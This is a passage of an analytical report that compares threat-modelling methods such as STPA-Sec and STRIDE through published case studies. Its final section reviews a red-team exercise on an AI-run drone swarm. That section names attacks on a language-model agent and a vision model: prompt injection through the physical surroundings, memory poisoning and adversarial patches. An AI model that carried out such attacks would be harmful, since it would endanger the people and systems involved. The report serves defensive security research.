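A valid finding is a scenario that could really happen in the system. Scandariato and colleagues required a threat to be relevant, applicable under the stated assumptions, and realistic as the team described it. Precision is the share of a method's findings that are valid. Recall is the share of a reference set that the method finds, where a reference set is a list of valid attacks that somebody compiled independently:

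$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{valid findings}}{\text{all findings}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{reference attacks found}}{\text{all reference attacks}}.$$

A finding that isn't in the reference set may still be valid, because the set may be incomplete. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) makes this point about vulnerability scanners. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon had experts review the "false alarms" from a different risk-assessment method, and some turned out to be possibly credible risks. Measuring precision therefore requires reviewers to judge each finding on its merits.

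Recall depends on the mix of attacks in the reference set. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) used applications deliberately built with known flaws. In one of them, a banking application with 63 flaws, Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool covered 35, or 56%, but none of the ten that involved an AI customer-support feature. Without those ten, its recall would have been 66%, and with more of them it would have been lower than 56%. A recall figure for a system with learned components therefore means little unless the reader knows how many of the reference attacks involve those components.

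Overlap and unique findings are two further measures for comparing methods. Overlap is the number of scenarios that both methods find, divided by the number that at least one of them finds. A unique finding is a valid scenario that only one method produces. Dividing a method's hours of work by its number of valid or unique findings gives the hours spent per finding.

### An invented comparison

Suppose one team uses method A and produces 30 valid scenarios in 40 hours. Another uses method B on the same system and produces 24 in 12 hours. Reviewers decide that 12 scenarios match. Adding the two totals would count those 12 twice, so the number of different scenarios is

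$$30 + 24 - 12 = 42,$$

and the overlap is 12/42, or about 29%.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid scenarios | 30 | 24 |
| Hours of work | 40 | 12 |
| Hours per valid scenario | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| Unique scenarios | 18 | 12 |
| Unique scenarios per hour | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Hours per unique scenario | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Unique scenarios per hour measures what a team gains by adding one method to the other. A team that has finished B can gain 18 scenarios from 40 more hours on A, or 0.45 an hour. A team that has finished A can gain 12 scenarios from 12 more hours on B, or 1 an hour. Starting with B takes less time, but a team that stops there misses 18 of the 42 scenarios.

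These rates are averages, so they don't predict how many scenarios a thirteenth hour on B would yield. If B is a pass through a catalogue, that hour may yield almost none, because the analyst has reached the end of the list. The rates also weight all scenarios equally. If most of A's 18 are system-level scenarios that could kill a patient, the extra 40 hours may be well worth it. A comparison should therefore count system-level scenarios and component attacks separately.

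An overlap of 29% may not show that A and B find different kinds of attack, because two people using the same method may not agree any better. In Jacobsen, Hertzum and John's *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, four evaluators analysed the same four videotaped test sessions. Of the 93 problems detected, 20% were found by all four and 46% by only one. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found such disagreement among experienced evaluators as well as novices. According to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, agreement between evaluators in this research ranges from 5% to 65%.

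An overlap of 29% is well within the range found in usability testing, although usability testing isn't threat modelling. To show that the methods themselves differ, a study needs at least two independent analysts or teams per method. If two teams using method A share 60% of their scenarios, while a team using A and a team using B share 29%, the method probably matters. If two teams using A also share about 29%, the low overlap between A and B is very little evidence that the methods differ.

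### Attacks that neither method finds

The overlap between two methods' findings also allows a rough estimate of how many attacks both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, then counting the marked ones in a second catch. Researchers first applied this technique, called capture-recapture, to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004).

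In the invented case, B found 12 of A's 30 scenarios, or 40%. If B finds 40% of all attacks, and it found 24, then the total must be 60. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_A n_B}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{12} = 60,$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of valid scenarios from each method and $m$ is the number that match. The two methods together found 42, which suggests that 18 remain. A version by Chapman that corrects for small samples gives

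$$\frac{(30+1)(24+1)}{12+1} - 1 \approx 58.6.$$

The calculation assumes that B is as likely to find an attack that A missed as one that A found. Suppose there are 60 attacks that either method could find, and A finds half of them and B finds 40%, independently of each other. A would then find 30 and B would find 24, with 12 found by both. If there are also 40 attacks that neither method can find, perhaps because both teams' diagrams leave out the training data, those three counts don't change. The estimate is still 60, although the true total is 100.

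More generally, let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the chances that A and B find attack $i$, with averages $\bar p$ and $\bar q$. If the two teams work independently and the number of attacks $N$ is reasonably large, then

$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{\bar p\,\bar q}{\bar p\,\bar q + \operatorname{cov}(p,q)}.$$

The covariance is positive when the same attacks are hard for both methods to find, which makes the estimate too low. It is negative when each method is good at finding attacks the other misses, which makes the estimate too high. This second case might well apply to STPA-Sec and a threat catalogue. The formula would give 60 even if the 42 known scenarios were all there are.

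El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated shared blind spots. Each simulated document contained 30 defects, and two equally able inspectors each had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. When all the defects were easy, the median Chapman estimate of the total was 30, the correct number. With ten hard defects it fell to about 22, and with twenty to about 14. The estimate was therefore least accurate when the inspectors missed the most defects, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

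Tests on software inspections support the same conclusion. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, conclude that software development doesn't fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture and that this leads to underestimates. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no model accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. An estimate from two threat-modelling methods can therefore be a reason to keep looking if it is well above the number of threats found, but a low estimate is not good evidence that few threats remain.

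### Threats to validity

Even when findings are counted carefully, the order in which analysts use the methods can distort a comparison. The easiest design is to have the same analysts use both methods, one after the other, but they already understand the system when they start the second. Suppose one team did all the work in the invented case, starting with A, and spent ten of A's 40 hours reading documentation. If it had started with B, those ten hours would have counted towards B, so A would have taken 30 hours and B 22. With the same findings, A would then produce 0.60 unique scenarios an hour and B 0.55, which reverses the ranking.

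Knowledge of the attacks also carries over from one method to the next, as it did in the insulin example, where one person worked through all four methods. A common remedy is to have half the teams start with each method. Using separate teams for each method avoids the problem, but differences in skill then matter more. The student teams in the study by Scandariato and colleagues found between 8 and 53 valid threats with the same method, and the team that found 53 had drawn the smallest diagram, with seven elements.

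When each method has only one analyst, the effect of the method can't be separated from the analyst's skill. McCormack, Read and Hulme, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, compared STPA with three other methods against a benchmark analysis, with a different analyst for each method. STPA had the highest hit rate, but this may be because the best analyst happened to use it. The number of analysts also matters. In Dallat and Salmon's study, individuals performed poorly but their pooled results were significantly more valid, so a method used by four analysts has an advantage over a method used by one.

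These problems remain even when the methods use the same unit. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) cites an experiment that found no significant difference between per-element and per-interaction STRIDE in precision, recall or productivity. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), Mbaka and Tuma repeated an experiment on the two variants because earlier results were inconclusive on some measures.

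Analysts may also go into more depth with one method than with another. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, applied STPA to three systems that change their own configuration while running. They wrote 12 loss scenarios for 8 unsafe control actions in a water heater, 33 for 29 in a sensor network and 60 for 45 in an underwater vehicle. The possible scenarios were "combinatorially many", so they wrote only one or two for each unsafe control action. They could presumably have written many more with more time, so the number of scenarios partly depends on when they stopped. Researchers can reduce this problem by setting the same time limit for every method, or at least reporting the stopping rule.

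Many comparisons come from people who developed one of the methods. Adamov and colleagues, for example, built ThreMoLIA and compared it with Microsoft's tool. They withheld the list of known flaws until scoring, but an expert still had to decide whether a vaguely worded threat covered a specific flaw. ThreMoLIA's best result on the banking application merged two configurations, while Microsoft's tool ran once, and Adamov and colleagues acknowledge that the costs were not equivalent. Judges who don't know which method produced a finding would help with the matching, but STPA-Sec and STRIDE use such different vocabulary that someone may need to rewrite the findings first.

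Finally, the reference set can favour a method if researchers take it from a catalogue that the method already uses. Scandariato and colleagues used the threat trees supplied with STRIDE to count missed threats, and they accepted a finding as valid only if it clearly matched an entry in those trees. This is reasonable in a study of STRIDE alone, but in a comparison it would count a genuine attack found with STPA-Sec as an error if the trees had no entry for it. Likewise, if the reference set came from ATLAS, an analyst using ATLAS could get perfect recall by going through every entry.

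A list of known flaws is more independent, but it can still favour attacks on components, because the makers of a deliberately vulnerable application put flaws into its code and configuration. The list might not include an attack like the delayed glucose readings, in which each part works as designed, and a method that found that attack would then get no credit.

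## Published analyses of one system by several methods

Three searches found no study that applies STPA-Sec alongside STRIDE, attack trees or ATLAS to the same machine-learning system or AI agent. Two covered the preprint server arXiv, one of them limited to papers from June 2025 onward, and the third covered the general web. Such a study may still exist, because the searches could have missed it and companies may keep their threat models private.

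Most of the papers the searches returned use a single method. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) applies STRIDE to a self-driving car. Some of the threats it lists for the car's AI also apply to ordinary software, such as malicious code that enters the decision-making AI through connected software, and a spoofing attack on the perception model that overloads the hardware. Without an STPA-Sec analysis of the same car, it is unclear whether another method, or just another analyst, would have done better. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey, lists several techniques, such as fault trees and bow-tie diagrams, that researchers have combined with STPA in one analysis rather than compared with it. Yun's *A Structured STPA-STRIDE Based Security Threat Modeling Framework* similarly merges STPA and STRIDE into one procedure for a vehicle's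 control unit.

The closest evidence comes from analyses of ships and cars, mostly without learned components. It gives some information about how the methods differ, but less about machine learning.

### A ship's ballast pump

*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022) is the closest match to the comparison in this report. CORAS is a risk method in which analysts draw diagrams of how attackers, careless people and failing parts could cause an unwanted incident. The system is a ship's ballast control, which pumps water in and out of tanks to keep the ship balanced and, as modelled, has no machine-learning components. A bridge controller collects data from radar, electronic charts and satellite navigation and sends orders to an engine controller, which starts the ballast pump.

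For STPA-Sec, Sahay and colleagues listed six losses, from late shipments to deaths, and five hazards. They then recorded 17 unsafe control actions for a single command, the engine controller's order to start the pump. For STRIDE, they applied its six threat categories to the bridge controller, the engine controller and the ballast tank's computer, which gave 18 entries.

The counts of 17 and 18 are barely comparable. The 18 comes from multiplying three components by six threats, so a fourth component would have made it 24. The 17 entries cover only one of the ship's commands, and most of them describe causes instead of unsafe commands.

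| What the entry describes | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| An unsafe command | Start with the wrong speed or water level; start when not required; run too long; run too short; start too early or too late | 5 |
| A compromised engine controller | Through a person, a component failure or a hacker, each listed once under "performed" and once under "not performed" | 6 |
| A cause elsewhere | Wrong parameters from the bridge; no command from the bridge; network failure; dead pump; congested channel; delayed feedback | 6 |

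The "not performed" column lists only causes, so the reader has to infer the unsafe control action, which is that the pump does not start when the ship needs it. Including this one brings the total to six unsafe control actions.

The causes are still useful because a full STPA-Sec analysis would develop them into loss scenarios, but Sahay and colleagues mostly leave them undeveloped. The entry about a hacker compromising the engine controller includes no point of access or attack technique, and they acknowledge that finding these requires a separate threat analysis of the component. The STPA-Sec half of the comparison therefore covers little of how an attacker would act.

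The STRIDE half is more concrete in places. For example, one route to the ballast computer is a service engineer plugging in an infected USB stick during maintenance. Sahay and colleagues also rated each threat for impact and likelihood, and seven were high risk: spoofing, tampering and denial of service on both controllers, and elevation of privilege on the bridge controller. No threat to the ballast computer was rated high risk, because it has no direct internet connection and an attacker would have to get through other systems first.

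The count of seven high risks depends on which likelihood ratings are used. The text gives every threat a medium likelihood, but the tables give 11 of the 18 a low one. On the tables' scale, high impact and medium likelihood make a high risk, so all 13 high-impact threats would have been high risks if the tables had followed the text.

Sahay and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec is good at identifying hazards from control actions and the system's structure, while STRIDE offers a structured way to list threats. The conclusion about STRIDE follows almost automatically from the method, because the grid always has eighteen cells. Filling the cells is harder. Sahay and colleagues acknowledge that it is not easy to see how anyone would spoof the engine controller, and that the result depends on the experience of whoever leads the session.

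The paper's case for STPA-Sec is weaker than it looks, because STRIDE could also have produced the example it gives. In that example, an attacker alters the parameters of the order, so the tank takes on the wrong amount of water although every component works. The paper's STRIDE analysis includes the same attack, as tampering with the command to the pump. It also includes a subtler one, in which false feedback about the water level leads the engine controller to give the wrong order.

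STPA-Sec does add timing and duration. The STRIDE tables have no clear counterpart to a pump that runs too long or an order that comes too late because feedback was slow. STPA-Sec also adds accidental causes, which are worth having but are not attacks. STRIDE adds repudiation and information disclosure, though Sahay and colleagues rated five of the six entries in those categories as low risk. Delayed readings also set STPA-Sec apart in the insulin example, which different analysts had set up.

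The methods also lead to similar defences against this attack, so the choice of method would have made little difference to what the shipbuilder did next. Sahay and colleagues use STPA-Sec to derive a limit on how far the water level may rise or fall, which protects the ship however the attacker got in. They use STRIDE to derive input validation at the engine controller and the tank, and CORAS to derive validation that stops anyone from setting parameters beyond a threshold.

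CORAS can also include people in the analysis, as STPA-Sec does. In one diagram, malware on the electronic chart leads the bridge to display a false route. Sahay and colleagues rate a change of course or a collision as unlikely because the crew keeps looking out of the window, but they give a wrong water level a medium likelihood because it can go unnoticed for a while. These ratings are judgements about the whole system, based on knowledge of how crews work, and Sahay and colleagues warn that CORAS depends heavily on such expertise.

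The study does not report the hours spent or the number of analysts, and it does not match one method's findings against the other's. It therefore cannot show how much work either method takes or how far the two overlap.

### A remotely operated boat

In *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018) reported the hours spent analysing another vessel, the ReVolt, a three-metre scale model of a concept ship. Although the title calls the boat autonomous, people operated it remotely at the time, and it lacked the sensors and functions to track other objects. Their description mentions no component that learns from data.

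One study applied STPA with STPA-Sec, FMVEA and CHASSIS to the same system. FMVEA examines how each component of a system could fail or be attacked. It uses STRIDE as its list of attacks, so it is a rough stand-in for STRIDE. CHASSIS starts from the ways people use the system, turns these into misuse cases, and works out the details in sequence diagrams.

| | FMVEA | STPA with STPA-Sec | CHASSIS |
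|---|---|---|---|
| What they analysed | The boat's embedded computer | Four commands: position, speed, course, access to the system | Operating and monitoring the boat from shore |
| Hours, before 23 more on mitigations | 55 | 82 | 82.5 |
| A typical finding | Someone jams the wireless link | A speed command arrives too late because someone has jammed the Wi-Fi | An operator skips the safety and security procedures while feedback and commands are running late |

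Torkildson and colleagues list the hours spent on each activity, including 23 hours on mitigations that could belong to either method. Added up, the hours come to 105 for STPA-Sec and 55 for FMVEA if the mitigation work belongs to STPA-Sec, but 82 and 78 if it belongs to FMVEA. Torkildson and colleagues attribute the greater effort of STPA-Sec partly to its having more activities than FMVEA, which is true only if the mitigation work belongs to STPA-Sec.

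Even the larger difference in hours may not be due to the methods alone. Thirty of the STPA-Sec hours went on drawing the control structure, and a team that already had one would save much of that time. But FMVEA was done first, so its 55 hours may include time spent getting to know the boat. Torkildson and colleagues consider a direct comparison difficult because one method covered a computer, another four commands and the third a use case.

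According to the paper's abstract, STPA-Sec and CHASSIS identified more hazards than FMVEA, but the paper gives examples instead of totals, so readers cannot calculate the hours per finding. An analysis of one computer would also be expected to yield fewer hazards than an analysis of how the whole boat operates.

The examples are more informative than the hours. FMVEA and STPA-Sec both found the jammed link, but FMVEA recorded it as an attack on one component, while STPA-Sec connected it to a speed command that arrives too late, which is much closer to explaining why the jamming matters. In another STPA-Sec finding, nothing is broken, but the operator sets a route and launch position although the dock hasn't permitted it, because other ships are leaving at the same time. This is an accident, though an attacker who could fake the dock's permission would produce the same result.

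STPA-Sec was worse at finding threats to information. Torkildson and colleagues included "loss of information" in their list of losses, which should help a method that neglects confidentiality, and it did lead them to some threats. But the later steps in their version of the method go through combinations of variables that matter for control, such as whether the boat is speeding up or slowing down, so the analysis can easily miss a problem like badly encrypted stored data.

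In *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) tried to fill this gap by testing five modelling techniques on the same boat as additions to STPA-Sec. They counted the threats that STPA-Sec alone had missed.

| Added to STPA-Sec | New threats | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram | 5 | Mostly missing encryption between components |
| Misuse cases | 2 | Data flow and encryption of communications |
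| Attack tree | 1 | Tampering with the Wi-Fi network |
| Business-process diagram | 1 | An operator installs a keylogger to steal information about manoeuvres and cargo |
| Diagram of social dependencies | 0 | – |

They conclude that the data-flow diagram, which STRIDE usually relies on, is the best complement to STPA-Sec. This is plausible, but the counts are weak evidence for it. If the five threats mostly result from missing encryption, a strict judge might merge several of them, which would shrink or erase the lead over the attack tree. The two threats from misuse cases may also partly repeat those five. There is no total for STPA-Sec alone, so it is unclear whether five is a large addition.

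The single threat from the attack tree is weak evidence about attack trees in general. Torkildson and colleagues saw the tree mainly as a way to arrange STPA-Sec's own prompts in layers, and they found the new threat by looking more closely at the Wi-Fi. A team that started from an attacker's goal, such as stealing the cargo list, might have found quite different attacks.

Most of the threats that STPA-Sec had missed concern who can read or alter data, and several are weaknesses in a single channel. This fits the expectation that STPA-Sec would be weak on component attacks that don't directly involve control.

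Torkildson and colleagues then reversed the order and did the security analysis before the safety analysis. They redrew the data-flow diagram without restricting it to flows that help to steer the boat, which added elements missing from the control structure, such as a 4G connection. With the new diagram, they found four more kinds of communication that need encryption, including that between the video cameras and the controllers. Yu and colleagues object to the original conversion, which turns each control action or feedback path into a data channel, because the resulting diagram inherits the gaps of the control structure. The omission of the 4G connection tends to support their objection. On a machine-learning system, the pipeline that supplies training data could be left out for the same reason, since it plays no part in steering the boat from minute to minute.

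Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a better design for this kind of study in *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method*. They worked as two independent teams so that work on one method could not influence the other. One team analysed a conceptual autonomous ship with an extension of STPA, and the other analysed the same ship with UFoI-E, which looks for uncontrolled flows of information and energy. They compared the methods' relative completeness and effort, and recommend a tailored combination of the two. The result does not transfer directly to this comparison, because a ship can be autonomous without learning from data and UFoI-E is neither STRIDE nor a catalogue. But the same design, with several teams per method and a system with a learned component, would answer most of the questions the other studies leave open.

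### Updates, batteries and keys in cars

Wei and Madnick compared STPA-Sec with CHASSIS on over-the-air updates, which let a manufacturer change a car's software remotely. According to Yu and colleagues, Wei and Madnick found that STPA-Sec identified more hazards and that CHASSIS was more suitable for analysing the life cycle of information. The boat analysis showed a similar split, with STPA-Sec stronger on operation and weaker on data. Counting hazards favours STPA-Sec, however, because listing them is one of its steps, whereas CHASSIS produces misuse cases.

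An update system needs no learned component, but a manufacturer could use it to send a retrained model to its cars, and an attacker who controlled the update route could replace that model. An STPA-Sec analysis of the updates would apply well to this attack. It would not help if the manufacturer had trained the model on poisoned data and then delivered it securely.

The best-known criticism of STPA-Sec also comes from an analysis of a car. In *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis*, Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016) applied the method to the battery management system of a hybrid vehicle, and criticised it for giving weak guidance on deliberate causes and neglecting confidentiality. Their main remedy was to add prompts to the last step, including tampered feedback, a manipulated control algorithm and deliberate congestion of the feedback path. They report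 that their changes led to better high-level security scenarios.

Torkildson and colleagues used these prompts on the boat, which may partly explain why they identified the late speed command. Their results are therefore evidence about an improved STPA-Sec and may overstate how well the original works. The complaint about guidance is also weaker now, because the later *STPA Handbook* includes adversaries among the possible causes. The complaint about confidentiality is stronger, because the boat study had the same problem even with the new prompts.

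The improved method's test case was a "self-optimising" battery manager, which may or may not use machine learning. The prompts would still suit a learned controller reasonably well, since data poisoning is one way to manipulate a control algorithm and an adversarial input is a kind of tampered feedback. However, an analyst would need to know these attacks already to make the connection.

Yu and colleagues replaced STPA-Sec's control structure with a set of functions, each with inputs, an algorithm and outputs. They applied both STPA-Sec and this variant to a Bluetooth key, which locks and unlocks a car from a phone. The variant's prompts cover a function that does not run, one that runs under improper conditions (such as wrong inputs or a risk of leaking data), and one that exceeds its time limits. They conclude that the variant identifies more information-related problems than STPA-Sec,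 and in more technical detail. As with the battery manager, the people who designed the variant also evaluated it.

The digital key involves no machine learning, but this variant might suit learned models better than the original STPA-Sec does. A fraud classifier is a function in this sense, whereas its score is hard to describe as a command. Applying the prompt about leaking data to the classifier points the analyst towards model inversion, which the original tends to miss. Training would have to be included as a separate function, or data poisoning would again have no obvious place in the analysis.

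### When the controller learns

Torkildson and colleagues consider none of their three methods sufficient for systems with a high level of intelligence and the ability to learn, because a black-box system is harder to review. They expect STPA-Sec and CHASSIS to work better than FMVEA on such systems, since the boat's operation stays the same however the software works inside. They had no such system on which to test this prediction.

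Much of the analysis would still apply if a learned model decided how much water the ship's ballast tanks should hold. An order to run the pump for too long would be just as dangerous, and a limit on the water level would protect the ship just as well, so the list of unsafe commands would need almost no changes. STRIDE's entries would also remain valid, because someone can impersonate, tamper with or overload a learned controller like any other process.

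The causes would be harder to work out for a learned model. An analyst can read ordinary software's code to see what the controller does when a water-level reading is missing or wrong. A learned model has no such rule to read, so the analyst has to test it, and an attacker can search for readings that the tests left out. Neither the 17 entries nor the 18 would lead an analyst to run these tests.

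Retraining adds a difficulty that did not arise in any of these studies. Torkildson and colleagues note that both FMVEA and STPA-Sec analyses need updating when the design changes, and they call for continuous verification of systems that learn. But retraining can change how a controller behaves without changing the data-flow diagram or the control structure, so the team could not tell from either one that its analysis was out of date.

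## A red-team test of STPA-Sec on an AI-run drone swarm

The ships and cars in those analyses mostly had no learned components, and nobody tried to get past the resulting defences. In March 2026, Walsh and colleagues presented an exercise in which a blue team (the defenders) used STPA-Sec to protect an AI-run drone swarm, and a red team (the attackers) used a modified version of the method to plan attacks on it. Neither team used STRIDE, attack trees or a catalogue, so the exercise can't rank the methods. It does give some idea of what people find when they use STPA-Sec on a system with learned components, and of how much two teams using it can differ.

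The swarm watches the perimeter of a military base. A single human operator tells a language-model agent what the swarm should do. The agent sends mission commands to the drones, and each drone's flight control system turns them into movements. A computer-vision model examines the sensor data and reports what it detects, and the agent alerts the operator.

### How the two teams worked

The blue team followed the usual steps, using a control structure of the actual system. It favoured mitigations that would help against many scenarios.

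The red team didn't have that diagram, so it worked out what any system of this kind would have to do, using a design method that Walsh and colleagues credit to Poh. It identified five responsibilities: decide on a mission plan, avoid obstacles and other aircraft, turn the plan into actions, keep the drone stable and on its route, and recognise and remember anything worth reporting. From these it derived unsafe control actions, and then attacks that could cause them. It favoured attacks that would work however the defenders had built the swarm, and noted what reconnaissance each attack would need.

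All five responsibilities turned out to exist in the blue team's system. Walsh and colleagues conclude that attackers can find the essential functions and their unsafe control actions with only black-box knowledge, meaning they know what a system does but not how it works inside. This could be an advantage over STRIDE, which depends heavily on an accurate diagram. But the five responsibilities are generic enough to fit almost any surveillance drone, and they can't have been the red team's only source. One of its attacks poisons the memory of a language model, and the team couldn't have inferred from the list of responsibilities that the swarm has such a model. The team must have known or guessed that, and must also have known that such memories are open to attack.

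Both teams named the same four losses: life or injury, equipment, the mission, and sensitive information. The blue team put life first and information last, while the red team put information first. The agreement is weak evidence about STPA-Sec, since anyone asked to think about drones guarding a base would probably produce a similar list.

The hazards also matched closely. The blue team listed seven and the red team six, mostly because only the blue team separated false alarms from missed intruders. Only the red team listed a drone becoming uncontrollable. The blue team's omission is less serious because it did list the two probable results, a crash and capture by the enemy. But an analyst who starts from "the drone becomes uncontrollable" has more reason to ask what a drone should do when it loses its radio link or its position, and several of the red team's attacks seem to exploit those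 situations.

### Twenty-one attacks

The red team came up with 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the blue team's system. The blue team had anticipated 10 of the 21. Ten of the 21 attacks succeeded, probably three fully and seven partially, and the other 11 failed.

Walsh and colleagues take the exercise as evidence that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks and develop mitigations, but the totals support this less strongly than they appear to. The 11 missed attacks and 10 successes add up to 21, so all ten successes could have been attacks that the blue team missed, or nearly all could have been attacks that it foresaw but failed to stop. Without a breakdown, readers can't tell whether anticipating an attack made it less likely to succeed.

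If the red team's list is the reference set, the blue team's recall was 10/21, or 48%. But the list isn't independent, because both teams used system theory. Both would tend to miss an attack that is hard to find with system theory, and that omission wouldn't lower the recall score.

The 48% may be more useful as a rough version of the baseline that any comparison between methods needs, which is how far two teams agree when they use nearly the same one. (The red team had a different job and less information, which probably increased the disagreement. Walsh and colleagues also give no total for the blue team's own attacks, so it isn't possible to calculate the overlap in both directions.)

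### Three ways to prevent an alert

Walsh and colleagues describe three of the attacks in more detail. All three are meant to cause the same unsafe control action, in which a drone issues no alert when an unidentified person is present.

In one attack, the intruders dress as friendly forces. The swarm works at a friendly base and must not raise an alarm for every soldier who walks past, so a good enough disguise should stop it from raising one for the intruders. The blue team planned to identify its own people with AprilTags, printed square patterns that a camera can read, like simple QR codes. Walsh and colleagues report that the attack fails.

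Another attack uses the adversarial patches described earlier. The blue team considered training the model on such patches and processing the images to weaken their effect. Walsh and colleagues do not judge whether these defences would work, and say that practical red teaming is needed to find out.

The remaining attack, which used ambiguous signatures to divert a drone from its route, succeeded. The blue team had no mitigation for it.

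These cases show how STPA-Sec organises an analysis around unsafe control actions. Starting from one such action, the analysis identified a disguise, a weakness in a model and a misused patrol rule as possible causes. An analyst who started with the vision model might well have stopped at the patches.

They also suggest that the outcomes were judgements rather than test results. Walsh and colleagues describe no flights, simulations or tests of the vision model, and the result for the patches would make little sense if someone had tried them. The total has only three categories (successful, partially successful and not successful), so someone had to classify the patch attack without knowing whether it works.

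The disguise attack's failure is also questionable, because a printed AprilTag contains an identification number but no secret, and an intruder who photographs one can print a copy. The attack might therefore fail when intruders don't know about the tags and succeed once they have copied one. "Ten of 21 succeeded" is useful to know but isn't a success rate, since it means roughly that someone thought the planned defences would not fully stop ten of the attacks.

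### What the attacks exploit

Walsh and colleagues name 20 of the 21 attacks, most in fewer than ten words. The table below sorts them by what the attacker mainly exploits. The sorting is this report's own and relies only on those short names.

| What the attacker exploits | Attacks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Prompt injection through the physical surroundings; false positives that poison the language model's memory; images that cause false alerts; detection failure in systems that classify by majority; adversarial patches | 5 |
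| Sensors and navigation | Blocking GPS so that a drone leaves its permitted area; GPS drift that causes a loss of reputation; mirrors that mislead the laser range sensor; "navigational helplessness"; sensor failures that trigger fail-safes; attacking while sensors are degraded | 6 |
| Physical limits and surroundings | Wires less than a millimetre thick; draining the battery; a collision with a building in bad weather | 3 |
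| Rules about alerts and investigations | Disguise as friendly forces; ambiguous signatures; making two drones investigate at the same time | 3 |
| Radio links and computing | Radio jamming; flooding the network or the processors | 2 |
| The operator | More alerts from the swarm than one person can handle | 1 |

In this classification, 15 of the 20 attacks exploit something other than a model. The three attacks on rules could also be classed as attacks on the vision model, because a disguise or an ambiguous signature exploits the limits of what that model can recognise. Reclassifying all three would still leave 12 of the 20 attacks outside the models.

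But an attack outside the model is not necessarily a system-level scenario. Misleading a laser sensor with a mirror exploits a weakness in one part, just as a patch does. The clearest system-level scenarios are the ambiguous signatures, the pair of simultaneous investigations, the overloaded operator and the fail-safes, because in each of them part of the system works as its designers intended and harm results. The disguise probably belongs with them, and so does the poisoned memory, which targets a model but seems to use the vision model's mistakes to corrupt the agent. That makes about six of 20, so the exercise is better evidence that the red team attacked many different parts than that it found many harmful interactions between them.

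### Whether STPA-Sec widened the red team's view

Walsh and colleagues claim that STPA-Sec leads red teams to examine the whole system, including the dependencies between components, rather than only the generative model. They had no red team working without STPA-Sec, so the claim depends on a comparison with how other people test AI systems.

Their main source for that is a 2025 review, led by Anusha Sinha at the same institute, of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional cybersecurity red teaming. According to the summary in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), all the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported planning the engagement with the system's owner, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its conventional software. The cybersecurity papers covered these stages better, but none reported an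 attack on an AI component. Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming* gives further figures from the review, including that 93 of the 99 AI studies used only direct prompt attacks and that 1% examined training data. These figures are second-hand, from a company that sells AI security, and its post also puts jailbreaking at 85% without explaining how that fits with the 93 of 99.

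Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also argue that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks interactions between models, users and their surroundings. The general finding therefore does not depend on one institute, and it seems fair to accept that much AI red teaming has been too narrow.

STPA-Sec may not be what made this red team broader, because the drone exercise differs from the papers in the review in its target as well as its method. The review covered generative AI, and a team that tests a chatbot has no GPS receiver to jam or battery to drain. Almost any competent team testing a drone swarm would think about radio links and collisions, so the target alone could explain most of the 15 attacks outside the models. This objection is weaker against the sentence about dependencies between components, because the target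 does less to explain attacks like the two simultaneous investigations.

There are also other ways to broaden a red team. Sinha and colleagues share some of the reasoning behind STPA-Sec, including that individually secure components can combine into a vulnerable system. But they recommend adding AI specialists to cybersecurity teams and cybersecurity specialists to AI teams, and modelling the goals, resources and techniques of specific attackers. That is closer to the thinking behind ATT&CK and ATLAS than to an analysis that starts from losses. Majumdar and colleagues also recommend mixed-skill teams. Walsh and colleagues don't describe who took part in the drone exercise, but if it had such a team, its members' experience may have mattered more than the steps they followed.

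The presenters also had some stake in the answer. One of them, Schulker, had already proposed STPA for software that contains language models (*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, 2024).

A STRIDE team would probably have found many of the same attacks. Jamming and flooding are denial of service, and false GPS signals are spoofing, so a diagram that included the sensors and radio links would have led the team to all of them. ATLAS already lists prompt injection, memory poisoning and ways to evade the vision model, so a team using it would have found those. The ambiguous signatures and the overloaded operator would have been harder for either team to find. These are guesses, but they suggest that any advantage of STPA-Sec is limited to perhaps a quarter of the list.

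The shared method may also have limited what the red team looked for. *AI Red Teaming Design Threat Models and Tools*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the general point that a team's choice of tools decides which weaknesses it can find. Its example is a team testing a bank's security. A tester who brings lockpicks can try the doors, but the lockpicks may look suspicious to employees and spoil an attempt to talk a way in.

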